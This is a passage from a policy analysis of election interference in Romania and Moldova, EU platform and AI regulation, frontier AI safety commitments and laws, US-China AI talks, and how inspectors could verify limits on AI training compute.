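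The harm he had in mind was real. More than nine million people had voted, and the state discarded their votes and later kept the leading candidate off the ballot. Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) called the damage to Romanians' trust in democracy grave. Annulling the election does not seem to have weakened the nationalists. Georgescu and Simion together won about 37% of the vote in November 2024, and Simion alone won 41% in the first round of the rerun.

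Defenders of the annulment can answer that campaign rules mean little if breaking them has no consequences. The Venice Commission said in general terms that gross violations of campaign finance rules can tilt an election, and that the rules would lose their effect if judges could never annul an election. A two-year investigation would also have come too late, because the winner would by then have controlled some of the institutions responsible for it. Romanians voted again within six months, and the nationalists came close to winning.

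Vance's argument also assumed that the case was about Russian advertising. The notes did not identify any, and the few hundred thousand dollars they mentioned came from a Romanian. As the Venice Commission observed, the ruling does not explicitly mention foreign influence, though it refers to national sovereignty and relies on intelligence about Russia. Supporters of the annulment made the same mistake. Democracy Reporting International, for example, wrote that the Court had based its decision on a finding of foreign interference.

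On the whole, the objection is stronger against the way Romania acted than against annulment itself. The Court could have made a narrower case about hidden spending, with named payments and a chance for Georgescu to respond. Instead, it relied on notes that did not establish their most serious suggestion, that Russia was involved, so anyone who doubted Russian involvement had a reason to doubt the whole ruling.

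### What Romanian investigators had established by December 2026

In September 2025 Alex Florența, Romania's prosecutor general, said Russia had influenced the 2024 election through a large hybrid campaign that used bots and trolls. His accusation was much firmer than anything in the declassified notes, but no court is known to have confirmed it.

The main cases against Georgescu concern alleged crimes other than election interference. A trial of Georgescu, Horațiu Potra and 20 others opened on 9 September 2026. Prosecutors allege that the two men planned to have people with military training turn protests violent (Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026)). They say the two men discussed this after the election was annulled, so even a conviction could not justify the annulment. On 12 November prosecutors also indicted Georgescu over an alleged €1.1 million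 fraud against a businessman (Reuters' *Romanian prosecutors indict former presidential frontrunner on fraud charges* (2026)).

Prosecutors also opened a case on the annulment in July 2026, after receiving 600 complaints about it, according to Marin (2026), *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*. The case concerns the events and does not yet name a suspect. In November AUR published its own report of more than 400 pages, which accuses the Court, the secret services and the European Commission (Rachieru (2026), *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*).

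President Dan has promised an official report since 2025. On 27 November 2026 he said that the Court had annulled the election over undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Nitu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Later that day he clarified that this did not rule out a Russian attempt to interfere (Popescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări*). Six days later he said Georgescu had had connections with Russia, which the report would describe in detail (Ionescu and Dinu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*). Two years after the annulment, the public had still not seen that evidence.

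### What investigators found in Moldova before the vote

Moldova had more warning than Romania. In October 2024, when it held a presidential election and a referendum on joining the EU, police said that a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman based in Moscow, had sent money to more than 130,000 Moldovans. The authorities, journalists and foreign governments therefore expected another attempt to interfere in the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, and had almost a year to prepare.

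A week before the vote, the BBC published an undercover investigation of a network that paid Moldovans to post propaganda. A BBC reporter had joined the network through Telegram. Organisers offered recruits 3,000 lei (about $170) a month to make TikTok and Facebook posts attacking PAS, the governing pro-European party. Payment was to come through Promsvyazbank, a Russian state-owned bank under Western sanctions. By the BBC's count, the accounts it identified had received 23 million views on TikTok since January. Moldova has 2.4 million people, though many of the views may have come from the same people or from abroad.

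AI played a small but definite part in this operation. The organisers taught recruits to write posts with ChatGPT, but warned them against using too much AI because the posts had to look natural. AI saved these paid amateurs some time, but they still provided the accounts, the local knowledge and the appearance of ordinary opinion, which the organisers apparently thought were worth paying for.

DFRLab also investigated paid "activists" and concluded that a Russia-linked operation had been using them since at least 2024. Five days before the vote, DFRLab connected REST, a new media outlet aimed at Moldova, to Rybar, a Russian organisation under sanctions. A month earlier, it had described more than 200 coordinated accounts that accused Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, of meddling in Romania's elections. The same accounts supported Georgescu and Simion, so influence operations were by then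 using the dispute over Romania's annulment.

The Moldovan evidence is better than Romania's because some of it came from inside the network. An undercover recruit can record who gives the orders, what they ask for and how they pay. Romanian investigators mostly had to infer this from activity on a platform. The Moldovan evidence still does not link the network to a named official in Moscow, and Russia denied interfering.

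### The G7's joint monitoring

Several members and associates of the G7's Rapid Response Mechanism, an information-sharing network set up in 2018, monitored the Moldovan election together from August to October 2025, in consultation with the Moldovan government. Analysts first recorded which stories known manipulation networks were already spreading and how these had changed since the presidential election of October 2024. With this baseline, they could distinguish stories that were new or growing during the campaign from ones that had circulated for a year. Romania's services do not seem to have had anything comparable in November 2024, when they had to decide within days whether a sudden rise was natural.

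The G7 RRM called this a milestone because its members had never jointly monitored hostile activity in real time. They concluded that pro-Russian actors and networks had promoted manipulative content to discredit the election and its results. Calling them "pro-Russian" does not mean that the Russian government directed them. The annual report's account of the monitoring does not estimate how many voters saw or believed the material, and does not mention AI. The G7 RRM did not publish its findings until the following April, so they may have helped the Moldovan government during the campaign but could not have warned voters.

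### What early exposure changed

Moldova's authorities acted on their own evidence on 22 September, when police searched about 250 places and detained 74 people over an alleged Russian-backed plan for unrest. Voters could read about paid posting and the outlets behind it before voting. PAS won just over 50% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats, and no court had to decide whether to throw out the result.

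The preparation may well have helped PAS win, but PAS might have won anyway. Sandu had won the presidency in 2024, when Moldova was less prepared. Voters were also thinking about the war in Ukraine, energy prices and the prospect of EU membership, and Moldovans living abroad voted heavily for PAS. Exposing the interference might also have helped PAS by letting it present its opponents as tools of Moscow.

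Moldova's defence of its election also restricted voters' choice. In the last days of the campaign, the electoral commission barred two pro-Russian parties over their finances. This affected fewer voters than Romania's annulment, but it raises the same question about how much proof a state needs before it takes such a step. A state can correct a mistaken warning much more easily than the wrongful exclusion of a party from the ballot.

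### What standard of proof an agreement would need

An agreement against interference would need different standards of proof for different consequences, and its parties would have to settle them before an election.

| Consequence | What the evidence should show | Romania, 2024 | Moldova, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning voters or platforms | Coordinated, deceptive activity | Yes, but most of it emerged after the first round | Yes, before the vote |
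| Accusing a state of breaking a promise of restraint | That the state paid for or directed the activity | Not in public | Partly, through a state-owned bank and sanctioned organisations |
| Annulling an election | Serious breaches that may have changed the result | Disputed | The question did not arise |

In Romania the published evidence would not have been enough to show that Russia had broken a promise. If an agreement accepted a phrase like "allegedly coordinated by a state actor" as proof, any government that wanted to leave could accuse another party and withdraw. Nor should an agreement require proof that interference changed votes, since neither country has such proof and nobody is likely to get it. An agreement would do better to define a breach by conduct, such as secretly paying people in another country to post about its election. Investigators could then prove a breach with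 bank records and the instructions those people received.

Moldova's experience suggests that monitors should agree on a baseline and start monitoring months before the vote. They would also need evidence of payments and access to people inside the networks, because the G7's analysts could identify only "pro-Russian actors" from public posts alone. Someone other than the accusing government would have to examine this evidence and publish as much as possible by a fixed date. Romania set no such date, so its president could keep postponing the official account of the annulled election.

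## European rules that turned promises into legal duties

TikTok had signed the Munich accord, but the European Union's case against the company over the Romanian election is based on the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a platform's worldwide turnover. The EU started in 2018 with voluntary promises much like those in Munich and gave them legal backing in 2025. Its experience is the closest available comparison for what the accord might have achieved with similar backing.

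### How the code on disinformation gained legal weight

The Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a set of standards that companies promised to apply to themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says the industry had never agreed on such standards before. The signatories strengthened the code in 2022. It now has 43 commitments and 128 measures, according to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *The Code*, and its signatories include fact-checkers and civil society groups as well as companies.

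Twitter left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company, and nothing in the code could prevent it from leaving. Nine months later, under its new name, X, it signed the Munich accord. One plausible reason is that signatories committed to much less under the accord than under the code.

In February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, agreed to make the code part of the Digital Services Act from 1 July. All the major platforms except X accepted this, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. Companies can still refuse to sign, but the Commission can now treat full adherence as an appropriate way for a very large platform to reduce its risks, and it calls the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for compliance with the Act. A platform that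 doesn't sign has to persuade the regulator that its own measures are good enough.

The prospect that the code would gain legal weight also gave signatories a reason to promise less. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the change took effect. Some parties to other voluntary agreements will probably also trim their promises before they become enforceable.

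### What the Act requires of large platforms

The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The Act's examples include changing a recommendation system and prominently marking deepfakes. An independent firm then audits the platform, which must publish the risk assessment and the audit report but may remove confidential parts. Qualified researchers can also ask for data.

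Suppose a platform's engineers realise that a few thousand coordinated comments could push a candidate's videos into everyone's feed. Under the Munich accord, the company could have noted the problem in an internal document and done nothing more. The Act requires it to record the risk and choose a countermeasure, and an auditor examines what it did. If the Commission finds the response inadequate, it can fine the company, with the amount based partly on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

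| Gap in the Munich accord | European rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The promises expired and companies could leave | The Act has no end date and binds non-signatories such as X | Smaller services escape the strictest duties |
| Nobody outside had to see a risk assessment | Yearly assessment, which the platform publishes | Confidential parts stay secret |
| Nobody checked the companies' reports | Yearly independent audit | The platform chooses and pays the auditor |
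| Researchers had no right to data | Access for qualified researchers | Platforms can obstruct it until somebody enforces it |
| Breaking a promise had no legal cost | Fines of up to 6% of turnover | Cases take years |
| Marking AI content only "as appropriate" | The AI Act's marking duty | Users can remove or avoid the marks |

The Act only partly solves the auditing problem. Platforms hire their own auditors instead of using the common fund that the Brennan Center proposed, although the Act sets rules on auditors' independence and forbids fees that depend on the result. "Reasonable" measures are also hard to audit, though the Commission's March 2024 election guidelines added some detail and the code's 128 measures add more.

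### What the reports and audits have shown

Reporting has become more regular than it was under the accord, whose signatories could skip an update without consequence. The platforms' reports to the European Commission for July to December 2025 include chapters on elections and data on how each company applied its policies.

These reports can contain useful facts. One from 2025 disclosed the largest covert network that TikTok had removed in Romania, and outsiders could compare its size with the intelligence services' claims. But the companies write the reports themselves and decide what counts as a network. When the regulators endorsed the code in February 2025, they told the platforms to fill gaps in their data and help develop indicators for measuring progress, according to CDE Almería's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

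The audits have contributed less on elections so far. In the first round under the Act, published in late 2024, auditors found failings at most of the large platforms, but they could not yet use the code as a legal benchmark. They could do that only from 1 July 2025, so no audit could cover a full year of the commitments before July 2026.

The code also has a Rapid Response System for elections, which is separate from the G7's Rapid Response Mechanism. Fact-checkers and civil society groups that have signed the code can use it to alert a platform to urgent material, such as a fake video released the day before a vote. The platform reviews the alert quickly but applies its own rules, so it may leave the video up. In February 2025, two months after Romania annulled its election, the regulators were still urging the platforms to finish the system and extend it to every national election.

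### The unfinished case over TikTok and Romania

The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 17 December 2024, eleven days after the Romanian court annulled the election. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), it is examining TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content, and the risk that coordinated accounts could manipulate the company's recommendation system.

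The Commission has an easier task than Romania's investigators did. It has to show that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a foreseeable risk, and much of the evidence for that is in the company's own records. It does not have to prove that Russia directed the accounts or that they changed the result.

Even so, the case has moved slowly. In January 2026 the Commission told two Romanian members of the European Parliament that it was collecting facts and reviewing evidence, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The two members called the Commission's reaction "unacceptably slow". In September Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, said the Commission should publish the results of its investigations into platforms (Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat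 să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026)). On 8 October a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was still requesting a lot of information from TikTok and that other European elections could provide more evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

The delay does not seem specific to election cases. The Commission opened another case against TikTok in February 2024, partly over the harm its recommendations might do to users' mental health. It took 33 months, until 6 November 2026, to reach a preliminary finding that the "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). That finding only begins the stage at which TikTok can defend itself.

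*TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) predicted some of this. It distinguished slow enforcement, which analyses risks and sets standards, from fast, politically charged enforcement in crises. The fast kind may have had some effect before any verdict. The Commission says its proceedings led TikTok to improve how it detects and labels political accounts. Romania's regulator, ANCOM, also held a stress test with the platforms in March 2025, before the election rerun. TikTok might have made some of these changes anyway after the public embarrassment, and researchers still found hundreds of impersonating accounts before the rerun.

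### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025, after a two-year case, the European Commission fined X €120 million. This was its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches. X's blue checkmark misled users, because X presented accounts as "verified" when anyone could buy the checkmark. X's public archive of advertisements was not transparent enough, and the company had failed to give researchers access to public data.

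The third breach accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, handled applications badly and limited how much data researchers could get and for how long. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision also bars other platforms from using high prices to keep researchers out, rejecting them because of where they work or live, or banning them by contract from collecting public data automatically.

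This matters for elections because outsiders need platform data to check a company's account of what it found. The Act gives researchers grounds to complain about X's prices, which the Munich accord did not. Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* describes a Berlin ruling, in a case brought by Democracy Reporting International, that researchers have an individual right to this data and can sue for it in the country where they are based, so they do not have to wait for the Commission.

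X eventually offered to give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and stop forbidding them to collect public data. The national regulators on the Board found this only partly adequate and judged the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions. The Commission still accepted the plan in July 2026, after clarifying several points (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit. Until the audit arrives in 2027, the remedy remains a promise that X can be fined for breaking. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, argues that researchers also need tested rules that apply to every platform.

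### The AI Act's marking and disclosure duties

Unlike the Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms, the AI Act regulates the tools that make the content. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can identify it as artificial. The marks must be effective, robust and able to work with other companies' systems, as far as technically feasible. The duty also applies to providers of open-source systems.

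Article 50 also requires those who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, though private individuals who post one for fun don't have to. Satire and fiction need only a discreet notice. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

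These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment agreed in May 2026 gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, so it is too early to know how well they are complying. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duties fill two gaps in the Munich accord, which left out text and let companies mark content "as appropriate". But the duties would have done little about an operation like DC Weekly's fake news site. Its operators could have copied marked text into a new file, losing any watermark stored outside the words, or run an open model and disabled the marking. The disclosure duty depends on the publisher's honesty, and a covert operator has every reason to ignore it. Marking will help more with the much larger number of people who use mainstream tools and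 don't try to hide it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Unlike the platform and AI laws, which bind companies, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would bind states. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI.

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* had 21 signatories by October 2026, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Ukraine and the United States, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. A Council of Europe leaflet says that all G7 members have signed, which is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, which are not listed separately.

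The convention is not yet in force, although the leaflet describes "a global framework in place". It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. According to the Council of Europe, at least three more months must pass after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified the convention on 5 December 2026, it could not have taken effect before April 2027.

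Article 5, on democracy, requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, and that "seek to protect" its own democratic processes, including people's ability to form opinions freely. This wording resembles the accord's "seeking to detect". A government could comply with an existing media-literacy programme, and a breach would be very hard to prove. The article is mainly a promise of defence, though a state that used AI against another country's election would at least be acting against the article's purpose.

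The convention also lets states exempt much of the conduct that matters most. Activities related to national security fall outside its scope, on the understanding that they respect human rights law and democratic processes, according to the European Commission's *COM(2025)265* (2025). Intelligence services would probably claim this exemption for any operation abroad. Each party can choose how to deal with private companies. The EU declared it would apply the convention's principles to them through the AI Act, while Ukraine said only it would take "other appropriate measures".

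Monitoring relies mostly on reports. Once the convention is in force, each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but no court can hear a complaint under the convention and nobody can impose a fine. So a treaty that binds states can be weaker in practice than a code that companies once signed voluntarily.

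### Speech, secrecy and American pressure

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce risks to public debate, a duty that could be read very broadly. Although the Act does not ban false statements, a company that fears a large fine may remove lawful posts to be safe, and the code's new status adds to that pressure. Defenders of the Act reply that platforms must also weigh freedom of expression when choosing their measures, and that users can challenge removals.

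The dispute sharpened on 28 January 2026, when Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the decision against X and called it the EU's "full secret censorship decision". *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes this as part of a long campaign to portray all European digital regulation as censorship. The censorship charge does not fit this case, because X was fined for misleading users and withholding information, and the remedies do not require it to remove any posts. The TikTok case will test the charge better, because if the Commission finds a breach, it may have to explain which political videos a recommendation system should have promoted less, and why.

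The Republicans had a better point about secrecy. The Commission presumes that the evidence it collects should stay confidential, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. It published its 181-page decision against X only in May 2026, more than five months after the fine (MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026)). Companies need some protection for trade secrets, but voters in Romania cannot judge whether two years of silence reflect careful work or a weak case.

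The United States has also retaliated. Less than three weeks after the fine, the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Act, and Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had tested image generators before the 2024 elections. It is unclear whether such pressure has softened enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine lower than expected, and the Commission later accepted X's plan against the Board's advice. But the Commission did fine X, and *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), published by the European digital rights network EDRi, took this as proof that the law "can bite". Rulings like the one in Berlin also make enforcement less dependent on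 the Commission's willingness to act.

None of these laws can be enforced against a foreign intelligence service. Russia and China have not signed the convention, and a fine on TikTok costs the Kremlin nothing. The European rules can only make interference harder to carry out and easier to detect. Easier detection may be the more useful effect, since in the Romanian case the clearest public link to the Russian state came from TikTok's disclosures, not the intelligence notes.

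## Promises already made on frontier AI and how they are checked

On 21 May 2024, three months after the Munich signing, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Eight of them had also signed the Munich accord: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *MSC Welcomes the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments"* (2024), the Munich Security Conference called the commitments a "welcome complement" to the accord. They deal with severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or developers losing control of a model.

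### The Seoul commitments

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable, and explain how it would test for those risks and reduce them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Keeping that promise could cost a company far more than keeping any promise in the Munich accord. But each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges the results, and the two governments appointed nobody to check.

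Outsiders can easily verify whether a framework exists. By the end of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, nine of the 16 companies had published one, five of them that month. Musk's xAI published only a draft and said it would revise it within three months, but missed that date and finished the revision in August. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, notes that four more companies joined after Seoul.

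In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Ten months after the deadline, four of the original 16 signatories had published nothing and two had published something narrower than they had promised.

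Companies can also change their published frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI explained this condition openly, but the condition makes its promise to hold back a dangerous model depend partly on what rivals do.

The best-known dispute over these promises concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short one on 16 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, under which companies should be open about how they carry out their promises and whether outsiders take part in testing. Google had called the first release "experimental" and said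 it was meeting its commitments.

The parliamentarians had a fair complaint. Google was late by any ordinary standard, since the public could use the model for three weeks before reading anything about its safety tests. But it is hard to prove that Google broke the promise as written, because the Seoul text sets no date for publishing such information and lets companies withhold some of it for commercial or security reasons.

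Four large developers had already agreed at the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 *Politico* report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised.

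### The White House promises and the Hiroshima code

The White House had obtained its own promises before either summit. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping to the original wording. For instance, the promise to research risks to society became four questions, on whether a company supported its safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each question where they found enough evidence.

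The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The 16 companies averaged 17% on the three questions about this commitment, and 11 of them scored zero.

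A zero may only mean that a company disclosed nothing, as with the Brennan Center's "not met" ratings. Wang and colleagues point out that only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and that a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Also, some of the 16 companies hardly develop any models of their own.

The July 2023 version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never caught up with the leaders had promised very little. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues found that neither version included a way to monitor what companies did. They recommend that signatories report on each commitment, for example after six months, and say what they would have done anyway.

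The G7's Hiroshima code has had a reporting scheme since February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and the labelling of AI content, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC. Meta did not take part. The common questionnaire makes it easier to compare companies and notice evasive answers, but the OECD does not check the answers against company records.

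### From promises to law

Several governments have since turned parts of these promises into legal duties for the largest developers.

| Law | In effect | Main duties | Who can check or punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The attorney general can seek fines |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
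| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Auditors, from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The Commission can demand documents, test models and impose fines |

California's law comes closest to the Seoul commitments. A developer still writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds, but it must follow that framework, and it breaks the law if it misleads the public about whether it does. The whistleblower protections matter because employees are often the only people who know whether their company ran the tests it claims. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, though no audit results will be available before 2028.

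The European rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models, including any that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it. Mistral signed, although it was on METR's list of companies without a Seoul framework. Much of what developers write under the code goes to the Commission but not to the public, so regulators can check more than voters or journalists can.

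In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. A *Lawfare* analysis that October called the result a de facto licensing system. In early November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

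Under the federal framework, government testers with a month's access could learn much more about a model than anyone can from a published safety framework. But the terms are secret, so outsiders can't judge how the testers use that access, what a company has agreed to, whether it kept its word, or whether the government treats competitors alike. Under California's law, the public can read a company's promise but has few ways to check it.

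### What governments have promised each other

At Bletchley in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together but did not promise to limit anything.

The next declaration had fewer signatories. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China. According to the UK government, ministers from 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, meaning the point at which a model's abilities would be too dangerous without safeguards. Outsiders could have checked that promise by looking for the thresholds. The Paris summit produced none, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its general declaration.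 The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 ended with another voluntary declaration.

The main talks are now between Washington and Beijing. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November". China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" and said "in November". The different names matter little as long as both mean AI in general, but neither quoted passage defines an incident.

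China's foreign ministry published a one-page summary that was "light on details", as Wu (2026) noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Shortly before the November talks, it was still unclear how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel and what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

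The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted their dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. But when Trump agreed to the dialogue in September, he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

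Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

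The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If so, the agreement is much broader than Xi's November 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also nearly impossible to verify, because neither army will let the other watch its commanders at work, and an officer who spends only two seconds approving a target chosen by AI has still technically taken part in the decision.

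Outsiders can partly check the warning channel. If a Chinese model causes damage that becomes public, the American government will know whether China warned it. But neither government can tell whether the other has concealed an incident. None of these agreements limits how powerful a model either country may build, so the two governments have not yet had to work out how to check such a limit, which would be harder.

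### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Most proposals for a limit would cap the amount of computing work that goes into training a model. Researchers measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that a cloud company, which rents out computing power, could apply to each customer:

FLOP = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of use × number of chips

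Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in ordinary training. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals for international agreements that would ban training above a certain size. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

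Limiting computation is a blunt way to limit danger. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that better algorithms will make smaller training runs dangerous, and that much of the risk comes from later training or from how people use a finished model. The advantage of such a limit is that large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity, which are easier to detect than new ideas.

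Inspectors would probably begin with a register of chips. They could follow new chips from factory to data centre fairly easily, because so few companies can make them. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, three firms make the necessary memory, and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the final assembly.

The main weakness is the chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

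### Finding hidden data centres

A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and would be very hard to hide. Smaller groups of chips are easier to hide. The main sign of a data centre from above is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

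Whether the small sites matter depends on the limit. The table pairs Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of different sizes with the time each site would need for a given amount of work, assuming the chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| H100 chips | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
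| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers unusual for so small a building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | Centuries |

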